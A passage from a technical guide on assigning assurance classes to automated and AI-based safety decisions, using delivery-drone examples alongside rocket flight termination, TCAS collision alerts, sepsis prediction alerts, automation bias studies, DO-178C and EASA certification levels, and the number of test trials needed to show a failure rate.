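The decision also moves from class 2 to class 3, because the monitor no longer depends on separate evidence. The 1 in 500 figure still relies on the recovery working half the time. A developer who follows the class 3 rule and does not count on an uncertain recovery would need a camera that misses at most 1 in 1,000.

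A thermal camera could restore the independence, since it detects body heat and doesn't need daylight. But it may miss people on a hot afternoon, when the ground is as warm as they are, and heavy fog can affect both cameras. The developer should therefore test both cameras together in the worst conditions the operating domain allows. If the recovery still succeeds at least 9 times in 10 when the main camera has missed someone, D3 can return to class 2.

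### A structure for each class

| Class | Suitable structure | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One channel with basic plausibility checks | D1 uses one forecast service and its own wind estimate |
| 2 | One main channel, with an independent monitor and a tested recovery | D3 uses a camera, with a thermal camera for the monitor |
| 3 | Different kinds of sensor that meet the limit without the uncertain recovery | D2 uses radar and a receiver for other aircraft's position signals |
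| 4 | Independent channels that must agree before the action, and a fixed rule for missing data | D4 uses two-of-three voting |

The classes differ mainly in when the protection acts. A class 2 monitor can correct a decision after the system has made it, but in class 4 every check has to finish beforehand. More protection isn't always better in the lower classes. A second forecast service for D1 could at most prevent a late parcel, and it would add cost and might disagree with the first.

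D2's two sensors also have different weaknesses, so each can detect aircraft the other misses. The receiver can't detect an aircraft that isn't transmitting, and the radar may lose a small aircraft among reflections from the ground.

### How rockets decide to destroy themselves

Rockets already have a class 4 decision much like D4. If a rocket veers off course, its flight safety system may cut the thrust or blow the vehicle apart, and nobody can undo either. Failing to abort could let the rocket reach a town, while aborting needlessly destroys a healthy rocket and drops debris on whatever is below.

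Traditionally, a person on the ground decided whether to destroy a rocket. Mobility Engineering Tech's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports that, because the command took time to send, that person had only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, and could destroy a rocket by mistake. The article adds that US federal launch sites were to require autonomous onboard units from 2025.

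The required quality of the system depends on the possible harm. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) measures that harm as the average number of casualties in areas the operator doesn't control, if a failure happened. The operator has to calculate this as though the rocket had no flight safety system, just as the severity ratings for the drone ignore its safeguards.

| Average casualties if the failure happens | Required system |
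|---|---|
| More than 0.01 | A highly reliable flight safety system |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | A flight safety system that meets the general rules for safety-critical systems |
| Less than 0.001 | None under this rule |

In its risk calculations, the operator may assume that a highly reliable system works 99.9% of the time. The implied 0.1% failure rate equals the miss rate of a single D4 channel, but a rocket spends much of its flight over the sea or empty land. The FAA's *Reduced Reliability Flight Safety System Design, Test, and Documentation* (2025), a Federal Register notice, invited comments on guidance for less reliable systems.

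Before launch, the operator has to define measurable limits for aborting. One common measure is the point where the rocket would hit the ground if its engines stopped at that moment. The rocket may pass some limits and fly on over a populated coast only if critical readings, such as engine pressure and rate of turn, are within their expected ranges. The system also has to act while it still can, so it must end the flight if vibration is about to exceed what the abort equipment can withstand.

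Losing all tracking data is harder to deal with, because the cause could be a harmless dropout, a rocket out of control, or one that has already broken up. The FAA describes a countdown that starts when the data disappear and triggers an abort at zero. Its length depends on the rocket's state when the data were lost.

| When the data disappear, the rocket is | Response |
|---|---|
| Already too far off course for a useful mission | Abort immediately, unless people are below |
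| Flying normally | Allow time for ordinary dropouts, but abort before the rocket could cross a safety limit |
| Over a populated area | Wait until a rocket flying normally would no longer endanger it |
| No longer able to reach a safety limit, for example because it is in orbit | Don't abort |

This is better than treating missing data as proof of either danger or safety. The developer chooses in advance, when there is time to work out where the rocket could go, so the system only has to measure elapsed time.

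D4 could use a similar countdown if the drone lost all its height, attitude and motor readings. The last trusted height would determine the countdown's length, because the parachute has to open before the drone falls too low. But the drone flies over a town for most of its journey and has only seconds before it falls too far, so it can't wait until it has passed the people below. Its developer therefore has to make a total loss of data much rarer than a rocket's operator does, for instance by giving each channel its own power supply.

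## Design the advice given to people

For D2, the drone's radar and receiver may detect another aircraft, but the remote pilot learns about it from an alert on a screen. Although the alert doesn't steer the drone, it can contribute to a collision if it is wrong, late or missing, or if the pilot has stopped taking such alerts seriously.

### What class advice deserves

Calling an output advice doesn't make it less critical. EASA wants the assurance effort to match both the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the AI. At one extreme, a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

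Full verification is hard because people tend to check only the advice they get. Suppose a planning tool marks unsafe landing places along the drone's route, and a planner compares each one with aerial photographs. The planner will find places the tool marked by mistake, but not a playground it missed. To find the playground, the planner would have to search the whole route, so the tool would save little work.

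In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a grid that sorts medical software by the patient's condition and the significance of the information the software provides. Software in Category IV has the greatest impact on patients.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
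|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software "treats or diagnoses" if its output leads to action immediately or soon. It "drives" management if its output guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" if nobody will act on the output soon. The grid sensibly combines severity with reliance, but the developer states the intended role, and a busy ward may rely on the software far more than that role implies. The grid also has no separate factor for whether the user can check the output.

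That factor is central to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January. Under US law, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as test results or guidelines, and it must support a professional's judgement without directing it. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that advises patients or their carers doesn't qualify for this exemption.

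In FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the last condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. Some of FDA's examples differ mainly in urgency. The agency intends to enforce its device rules for the software on the right but not for the software on the left.

| Device rules not enforced | Device rules enforced |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
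| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time readings, to guide immediate action |

Each example on the left gives a single recommendation, which the FDA tolerates only if no other option is clinically appropriate. The National Law Review notes that the agency hasn't explained how it will judge whether another option is appropriate.

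Sorting advice by the user's role alone can also understate the risk in urgent cases. Festor and colleagues assign level 1, the least demanding of their levels that involve AI, to software that detects strokes in brain scans and alerts doctors. But a doctor who has come to wait for these alerts may treat a stroke late if no alert comes. The FDA would regulate this software as a device because it analyses images.

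The four-class rule can be extended to advice as follows. The decision's own class is always the upper limit.

| What the user does with the advice | Class of the advice |
|---|---|
| Checks it fully against separate evidence, including for omissions, before acting | 1 |
| Relies on it, but tests show that the user catches its errors in time | 2 |
| Relies on it, and may or may not catch its errors in time | 3 |
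| Acts on it without a check | Same as the decision |

The planner's map of landing places can be in class 1 if the planner searches the whole route before the flight. The D2 alert is in class 3 because the remote pilot has seconds to respond and can't look out of a window.

### When an alert is worth giving

A needless alert has a cost, such as an unnecessary turn, and so does a missed one. Let *p* be the probability that the conflict is real given the sensor readings, *F* the cost of a needless alert and *M* the cost of a missed one. Alerting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and staying silent costs *pM*. The alert is the better choice when

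*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If missing a conflict is 1,000 times as bad as a needless turn, an alert is justified when the probability of a conflict is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. This assumes that an alert about a real conflict always prevents the harm. If the pilot's response works only half the time, alerts prevent half as much harm, so the threshold doubles to about 0.2%.

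For D2, suppose that 1 tracked encounter in 1,000 is a real conflict, and that the sensor detects 99% of these but raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. These figures are illustrative. In 100,000 encounters, the results are:

| | Real conflict | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| No alert | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about 1 alert in 51 is real, even though the sensor is right at least 95% of the time in both real conflicts and harmless encounters. Harmless encounters outnumber real conflicts by 999 to 1, so false alarms in a small share of them make up most of the alerts. Catching every conflict would barely change the ratio, but halving the false alarms would improve it to about 1 in 26.

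One in 51 is just under 2%, nearly 20 times the threshold, so the system should still alert the pilot. It should stay silent in the other encounters, because only about 1 in 95,000 of them is a real conflict.

### What needless alerts do to trust

The calculation treats each alert separately, but a pilot who has seen 50 needless alerts may be slower to act on the next. An alert that the calculation justifies can therefore make later ones less effective.

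Suppose the developer could choose a stricter setting that detects only 90% of real conflicts but raises false alarms on 0.5% of harmless encounters. About 1 alert in 7 would then be real. The table gives the total harm from 100,000 encounters, counting a needless turn as 1 and a missed or ignored conflict as 1,000.

| Setting | Pilots follow every alert | Pilots follow 90% | Pilots follow half |
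|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, 1 in 51 real | 6,000 | 15,400 | 53,000 |
| Strict, 1 in 7 real | 10,500 | 19,400 | 55,200 |

The sensitive setting does better in every column, where pilots follow the same share of alerts at both settings. But they may well follow a smaller share of the sensitive setting's alerts. If they follow 90% of the strict alerts, the sensitive setting is worthwhile only if they follow at least 86% of the sensitive ones. The developer can't work out these shares from the sensor's figures, and so has to measure how pilots respond at each setting.

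Automatic action avoids part of the problem, since software responds to the fiftieth false alarm as it did to the first. In D2, however, a pilot who has rightly cancelled 50 automatic turns may distrust the system and cancel one that was needed.

Staged alerts are another way to ease the conflict. The first stage only directs the pilot's attention, so a needless alert does little harm and the threshold can be low. The second stage comes after more readings and requires action. If those readings removed 95% of D2's false alarms and kept 99% of the real ones, about 98 real and 250 false alerts would remain, so more than 1 in 4 would be real. This assumes that errors are independent between readings, but a flock of birds that looked like an aircraft once may do so again. The extra readings take time, but the pilot can use it to assess the situation.

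### How airliners warn of a collision

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has warned pilots in two stages for decades. It exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft to work out whether any is on a collision course. The first stage is a traffic advisory, in which a voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol changes shape and colour on a display. The pilots should look for the aircraft but not manoeuvre.

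The second stage, a resolution advisory, is an instruction such as "Climb, climb" or "Level off, level off". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from the airlines' association IATA and Europe's air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, says pilots should respond within 5 seconds, even if a controller has told them to do something else. They should also follow the instruction when it conflicts with what they see, because the aircraft they can see may not be the one TCAS has detected.

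A resolution advisory is designed on the assumption that pilots will act on it without an independent check. Although it is called an advisory, it should therefore have the same assurance class as the decision to climb or descend.

### How often pilots follow the instruction

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from Europe's busiest airspace to check whether pilots comply with resolution advisories. They examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds and rated those they could assess by two methods.

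| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the one TCAS called for, so it can fail a pilot who responds as expected. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted 5 seconds to react, then accelerates downwards at the expected rate, needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required vertical speed and so just fails at 8 seconds. Most of the "opposite" responses were also late rather than wrong, typically from aircraft that were climbing fast and had not yet levelled off. Among responses to instructions to stop climbing, the share classed as opposite fell from 42% after 8 seconds to 14% after 16.

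The lenient method is the fairer measure because it allows for reaction time and acceleration, but it still gives only 54% compliance after 12 seconds. A developer who assumed that nearly all pilots follow a clear instruction would greatly overestimate compliance.

Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons, but needless alerts are a plausible one. About 65% of the instructions were to level off, which TCAS typically gives when an aircraft is quickly approaching its assigned height and another is flying at the next level. TCAS doesn't receive the assigned height, but the pilots know it and may see no need to level off early. Needless alerts can't be the whole explanation, because instructions to climb had the lowest compliance, 22% by the strict method.

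Pilots also seem more likely to follow an instruction that matches what they are already doing. By the lenient method, 40% of aircraft that were already climbing followed an instruction to climb, compared with 2 of the 22 in level flight. Training may also be partly to blame. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that some of the rarer and more demanding instructions appear in training only about 30% of the time.

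The effect on safety is harder to measure, because few of the encounters were close. In those where TCAS told an aircraft to descend, the average vertical gap was 407 feet when the pilots complied (four cases) and 60 feet when they did the opposite (two cases).

Safety simulations also need realistic figures for how often people follow advice. In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss warn that models that treat all encounters alike can underestimate the collision risk in encounters where pilots are unlikely to respond.

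A first-stage alert can also prompt people to manoeuvre too early. IATA and EUROCONTROL report that pilots occasionally turn or change height after only a traffic advisory, and that this has brought aircraft closer together or created a conflict with a third aircraft. The drone's first-stage alert should therefore look and sound quite unlike the second-stage alert, and its display should make clear that no manoeuvre is called for yet.

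### The alerts that designers leave out

Suppressing alerts protects trust, but it can remove an alert that somebody needs. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. According to the NTSB, the airliner's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. They could not get an instruction to climb, because TCAS blocks resolution advisories when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground.

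The designers chose that limit because aircraft waiting on the ground used to set off nuisance alerts in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to reduce these alerts, but nobody adjusted the limit. An instruction might not have saved the airliner, which was already low and had little room to manoeuvre. But a developer who suppresses an alert should record the reason and check later whether it still applies.

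The warning the crew did get did not include the helicopter's direction. To find the helicopter, they had to work out its position from the display and then look outside in the dark. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the traffic. NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation to the agency's board, gives an example of a fuller callout from another system: "Traffic, two o'clock, high, two miles, descending".

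Better predictions can reduce needless alerts without reducing protection. ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, uses a table that weighs the benefit of each possible instruction against its drawbacks, including disturbing pilots unnecessarily. One option is to do nothing. In simulations, the version for large aircraft improved safety by 20% and gave 65% fewer alerts, but the NTSB found that no aircraft was yet using it in service.

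### An alert for sepsis

Hospitals face the same trade-off. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that warned doctors about patients likely to develop sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. About 12% of the alerts were right, so doctors had to assess roughly eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

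A larger share of alerts were real for the sepsis model than for D2, where only 2% are. But D2's sensor misses 1 conflict in 100, while the sepsis model missed 2 in 3 cases of sepsis. The share of alerts that are real is therefore a poor measure of a system's quality unless the developer also reports how many cases the system misses.

An alert must also add to what the user already knows. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the Epic model did no better than chance on predictions it made before doctors had begun to test or treat for sepsis. A warning that comes once the doctor suspects sepsis may look accurate in the records without being useful to the doctor.

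These results describe an old version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic released a revised model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024 the FDA authorised a different AI tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. The 2021 figures don't show how well the revised model or the ImmunoScore performs, so a hospital would need to measure that on its own patients.

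### When people trust advice too much

People may also trust advice too much. The FDA calls this automation bias and distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because no advice came. It expects the bias to be worse in urgent situations.

Experiments suggest that expertise only partly protects people against wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

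Training in AI may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave AI-trained doctors chatbot recommendations for written cases. Doctors whose recommendations included deliberate errors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose recommendations had none.

Showing the reasons for the advice, as FDA recommends, did little to offset bad advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), a study of 457 clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without AI, but only about 62% with advice from a deliberately biased model. Adding pictures of the areas behind the model's answer raised accuracy only to 64%, even though the pictures often highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

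This is a problem for any rule that lowers the class of advice because the user *can* review its basis, since being able to check doesn't show that people do. FDA says developers may need usability tests in some cases, but such tests should be required for recovery credit. The tests should mix deliberately wrong advice and missing advice with enough correct advice that users don't expect errors, and the developer should count how many errors users catch in time.

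Asking people for their own answer first may reduce over-reliance on the system's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People liked these designs less, and the designs take time to use. They could suit the planner who checks landing places the day before a flight, but not the pilot with an aircraft approaching.

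### What to display in each class

A display should help the user decide whether to act on the advice and how soon. The most important things to show are how confident the system is, where its information came from, how much time is left to act, and what happens if the user does nothing.

| Decision | Confidence | Source | Time left | If the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, class 1 | Range of the wind forecast | Forecast service and age of the forecast | Until the charge no longer covers a change of route | The drone takes the new route |
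| D2, class 3 | First stage: how often such alerts have been real. Second stage: none | Radar, receiver or both | Until a command would come too late | The drone turns by itself |
| D3, class 2 | Whether the monitor agrees that the place is clear | Main and thermal cameras | Until the drone can no longer divert | The monitor diverts the drone if it detects someone |
| D4, class 4 | Whether the channels agreed | The readings behind each channel's verdict | None for a decision | The drone has already acted |

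The confidence level shown to a pilot should be based on measured results, because a neural network's own confidence score may be unreliable. The system should show it in the first stage of an alert, while the pilot is still assessing the situation, and omit it from instructions that call for immediate action. For example, a resolution advisory on an airliner shows a green arc for the vertical speeds to fly and a red arc for those to avoid, but no probability.

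The display should show the source of each indication, because two indications may come from the same sensor, and a pilot who doesn't know this may take them for independent confirmation. It should also show when an input is missing or out of date. The FDA recommends this for medical software but also warns against information overload, so details that the user doesn't need immediately should be available in one step.

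The countdown should end at the last moment when the user can still help. In D2, the radio link takes 1 second and the manoeuvre 10, so the pilot's countdown should reach zero 11 seconds before the predicted collision. A countdown to the collision itself would overstate the pilot's remaining time to act by 11 seconds.

Alerts should list doing nothing as an option and state its result, such as "Drone turns right in 5 seconds". Otherwise, a pilot may press a button just because an alert appeared, and in D2 the wrong button cancels a necessary turn. In D4, prompting the pilot for a decision would be misleading. The pilot needs to know that the parachute is open, where the drone will come down, and how to ground the rest of the fleet.

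## Set the amount of testing and recheck the class in service

The developer has to show that the drone meets the requirements described so far for error limits, monitors and alerts, and a higher class requires more evidence. Published standards mostly add tasks at each level, but for sensing functions a developer can also count mistakes.

### Conventional software

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, lists objectives for the developer, such as showing that the source code complies with the requirements. The worst effect a failure could have determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives apply.

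| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, checked independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An independent check is one that somebody other than the author carries out.

The largest step is from level D to level C. At level D, the developer mainly shows that the software meets its top-level requirements. At level C, the developer also writes detailed requirements, reviews the code against them, and shows that the tests have run every statement. At level B, the tests must also cover both outcomes of every decision in the code.

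Level A adds only two objectives: checking any machine code added by the compiler that nobody can trace to the source code, and meeting a stricter standard of test coverage. Suppose a simplified version of D4 should open the parachute if the drone is airborne and is either tumbling or falling too fast, but the programmer has typed "and" in place of "or". Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, produce both outcomes, and the faulty code passes both. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. One test therefore has the drone airborne and tumbling but not falling too fast, and the faulty code fails it because the parachute stays closed. Testing four of the eight possible combinations is enough here.

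On the civil DO-178C scale, D2 would be at level A, and D3 and D4 would be at level B. These levels depend only on severity, so D4 would have two fewer objectives than D2 even though nobody can undo it. A developer who uses the four-class rule should treat the DO-178C level as a minimum and add whatever else the class requires.

The Department of Defense's tasks also accumulate, from safety tests alone at criticality index 4 to adding an analysis of the code at index 1. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for the US armed services by the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, divides this work into 13 tasks, starting with a management plan and reaching test planning only at the tenth. The buyer and developer may adapt the list for each programme if both approve the changes. The buyer must write the tasks into the contract,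 or the programme will probably fall short of the safety requirements.

### Functions that learn from data

These methods work badly for a neural network. Processing a single picture can run every statement in the network's code, so full coverage doesn't show whether the network recognises a child. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned aviation standard, notes that training also sets the network's inner workings, which engineers can't trace directly to the function's purpose.

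EASA's 2024 guidance directs much of the assurance work at the data and the training. Its table of objectives has five columns for assurance levels. In each column, an objective is required with independence, required, or left to the applicant's discretion. Some objectives apply only when the AI has more authority relative to the human.

For D3's camera, the objectives would include keeping separate pictures for training, validation and testing, and giving a numerical bound on how much worse the network may do on new pictures. The developer would have to test the network in adverse conditions, then test it again after converting it to run on the drone's computer. The drone would also need to monitor whether its pictures still resemble those the network can handle.

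The table has columns for the most critical levels, but EASA doesn't yet accept applications at every level in the table. The 2024 limit excludes items at aviation levels A and B, as well as air traffic software at the two strictest software assurance levels (SWAL 1 and 2) and the three strictest levels of a related scale (AL 1 to 3). EASA's table puts level C in the same column as SWAL 2 and AL 3, but of these three, EASA accepts only level C. If the example drone had to meet this guidance, it could not use a level B neural network to choose where to land.

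This roughly matches what developers have achieved. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that machine learning has proved compatible with conventional assurance up to level C in selected applications, such as recognising runway signs. It describes standard verification as insufficient for higher levels.

### Whether EASA's limit has changed

EASA published its proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They would keep a limit on how critical AI systems can be. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposal, EASA describes "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" but doesn't name the excluded levels. The proposal would also bar certified systems from learning in operation. Developers would have to retrain them offline and release each update through a controlled process. A second proposal is meant to connect these general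 rules to the existing rules for each part of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) also reports this move towards domain-specific requirements.

In 2024, EASA allowed no reduction in the required assurance level for items inside a machine-learning component. The proposed third issue of its concept paper, from June 2026, may loosen this position. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an AI that makes operations safer overall could have its required level lowered by one. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures.

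If this change were adopted and levels A and B stayed excluded, a level B function that earned the reduction might become acceptable at level C. That could help D3 but not D2, whose failure would be catastrophic. The developer would need good evidence of the overall benefit and should not count it again as recovery credit. Both documents are still proposals, so a developer planning a level A or B network today should assume that EASA will refuse it.

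### Standards for safety-related AI

The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI by how it can affect a safety function. It has six usage levels.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | Network that chooses the landing place |
| A2 | Part of that system, but can't make its decisions automatically | Network that only reports a worn sensor |
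| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that decides automatically | AI tool that helps write the parachute code |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that doesn't | AI tool that helps design the pilot's display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Route planner that leads the drone into more conflicts |
| D | Outside it, and separated so that it can't affect it | Software that photographs the delivered parcel |

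The report also has three technology classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. No adequate set of methods is known for Class III.

Usage levels help developers find AI they might overlook, such as the tool that wrote the parachute code. But the levels don't measure harm or recoverability. D3's network is at A1 with or without a monitor, so a developer still needs an assurance class for the decision.

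TR 5469 offers only guidance. Its planned successor, TS 22440, would set requirements. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-related systems, listed TS 22440 as a draft in June and pointed to an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

Aviation's standard for machine learning, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish it in June 2026 and were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group's page, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

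The August 2025 draft covers only networks trained on labelled examples that stop learning before they enter service. Developers may use it up to level C, SWAL 2 and AL 3, so its scope for air traffic software is wider than EASA's 2024 limit. If the hazard assessment gives a stricter level, the standard doesn't apply. The draft leaves reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, for a later issue.

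### How many trials a failure rate needs

Sensing functions also need a test of how often they fail. Suppose the camera's true miss rate is *p* and its misses are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *p*, the developer needs enough trials to make this probability 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

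*n* ≥ about 3 ÷ *p*

D3's possible limits, from the earlier calculations of recovery credit and shared cameras, need the following numbers of trials.

| Monitor | Highest miss rate | Trials without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Uses the same camera | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| None, or no credit for it | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

A trial is one approach to an occupied spot, and 300 pictures of the same person on the same lawn are closer to one trial than to 300. The camera has to meet its limit for each group of people in each kind of light, so five groups in three kinds of light need 15 × 300 = 4,500 trials, even at the loosest limit.

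A camera that only just meets the limit, with a true miss rate of 1 in 100, has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. A camera with a tenth of that miss rate passes 74% of the time. The developer can plan a longer test that allows one miss, which takes about 474 trials instead of 300. If the camera misses once in a 300-trial test and the developer fixes the fault, the repaired camera needs a new test, and the other 299 trials don't count towards it.

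For D4, needless deployments are much easier to test for than missed ones. With the shared failures assumed earlier, two-of-three voting gives a needless deployment about once in 19,000 flights. To check this figure, the developer can run the D4 software on ordinary deliveries with the parachute disconnected. This would take about 57,000 flights without a false trigger, which a fleet can do. A missed deployment has the same probability per loss of control, so the equivalent test would take about 57,000 losses of control, nearly all of which would have to be simulated.

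### Why tests can't reach one failure in a billion hours

The civil limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. By the same calculation, testing to show that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of nonstop flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000.

Two papers from 1993 explain why very long tests are hard to avoid. Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers several alternatives. Reliability growth models predict future failures from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, but at such low failure rates they also need impractically long tests. Multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs gives a very small number, but this assumes that the programs fail independently. Butler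 and Finelli show that confirming this assumption would take about as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini ask what failure-free operation should lead an engineer to expect. If the engineer starts with no view about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible, then after *t* hours without a failure

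P(no failure in the next *s* hours) = *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

A fleet that has flown 10,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of flying the next 10,000 without one. For a 99.9% chance, it would need almost 10 million failure-free hours.

An engineer who already had strong reasons to trust the software could be more confident. But the engineer could not conclude from a feasible test that the software fails less than once in a billion hours without being nearly sure of that beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that good development practice or experience with similar products can justify such a strong belief.

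Tests are still useful despite these arguments. D3's limits can be tested because they apply to each occupied landing spot. Showing directly that D3 causes harm less than once in 10 million flight hours would take 30 million hours of flying. Breaking that rate down into steps makes testing feasible, but the result then depends on the steps being right and on how failures in one step affect the next.

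### What proof, simulation and monitors add

A formal proof covers every case that its model allows, including cases no tester would think of. It suits the part of D4 that counts the votes. Each of the three channels can report a loss of control, report normal flight, or be dead, so there are only 27 combinations. A developer can prove that the drone never opens the parachute on one channel's report alone, or test all 27 combinations. Neither method can establish that the drone is actually tumbling when a gyroscope indicates that it is.

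Proof helps less with D3's camera, because nobody can write an exact mathematical definition of a picture with a person in it. For some networks, developers can prove that a small change in brightness won't alter the answer, which is useful if the original answer was correct.

Simulation lets a developer test rare situations many times, such as a million emergency landings in fog, without endangering anyone. If the camera never misses a person in those landings, the developer can be 95% confident that its miss rate *in the simulator* is below about 3 in a million. But if the simulated grass is too short to hide a child, the real miss rate could still be 1 in 50, and another million simulated landings won't reveal it. The developer therefore needs to run some of the same trials in the real world, particularly the difficult ones, to find out whether the simulator predicts their results.

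A runtime monitor can prevent harm from faults that testing missed, but the developer still needs evidence that it works. D3's recovery has to succeed at least 9 times in 10 when the camera has missed someone. To be 95% confident of this, the developer needs 29 such cases with no failed recovery. If the camera misses 1 occupied spot in 100, collecting 29 misses takes about 2,900 trials, almost as many as the 3,000 needed without a monitor.

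The developer can avoid most of those trials by causing the misses on purpose, for example by switching off the main camera. But switching off the camera tests the monitor mainly in easy conditions, whereas real misses happen in fog or long grass, where the monitor may fail too. It is better to cause misses under realistic conditions, with people under foliage or in thick smoke.

None of these methods is enough by itself. A review of certification methods for machine learning, cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural constraints each meet only some of the objectives.

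### Whether more process means fewer failures

Critics of assurance levels object that a longer list of tasks doesn't prove that software fails less often. This objection is serious for the step from level B to level A, where the civil limit on failures becomes a hundred times stricter but DO-178C adds only two objectives and 12 independent checks. Nobody has shown that this extra work makes failures a hundred times rarer.

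Defenders reply that the levels were meant to direct attention to the software that could do the most harm, not to produce failure rates. The extra tasks do find faults, as in the parachute example, and airliner software has a good safety record. But that record has other possible causes, such as cautious design, backup systems and pilots, so we can't tell from it how much each objective contributes.

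Judging by the famous failures, more checks on code would often miss the cause. MCAS and Schiaparelli's landing software largely did what their designers intended, but the designers had made wrong assumptions, about pilots in the first case and a sensor in the second. Testing those assumptions would have been more useful.

Littlewood and John Rushby offered a more careful defence in 2012, arguing that good process can support a belief that a simple piece of software has no relevant faults. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure of this for D4's voting software, and tests show that it would fail at most 1 time in 1,000 if it did have a fault. The overall probability of failure is then at most 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. But the 90% is a judgement that nobody can check by counting, and it would be hard to defend for a neural network, which everyone expects to make some mistakes.

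The objection doesn't justify dropping the tasks, because for complex logic there is often nothing better. Over several projects, recording which tasks find serious faults and which faults appear only in service would show where the effort is worthwhile.

For the four classes, the work could increase as follows.

| Class | Evidence before service |
|---|---|
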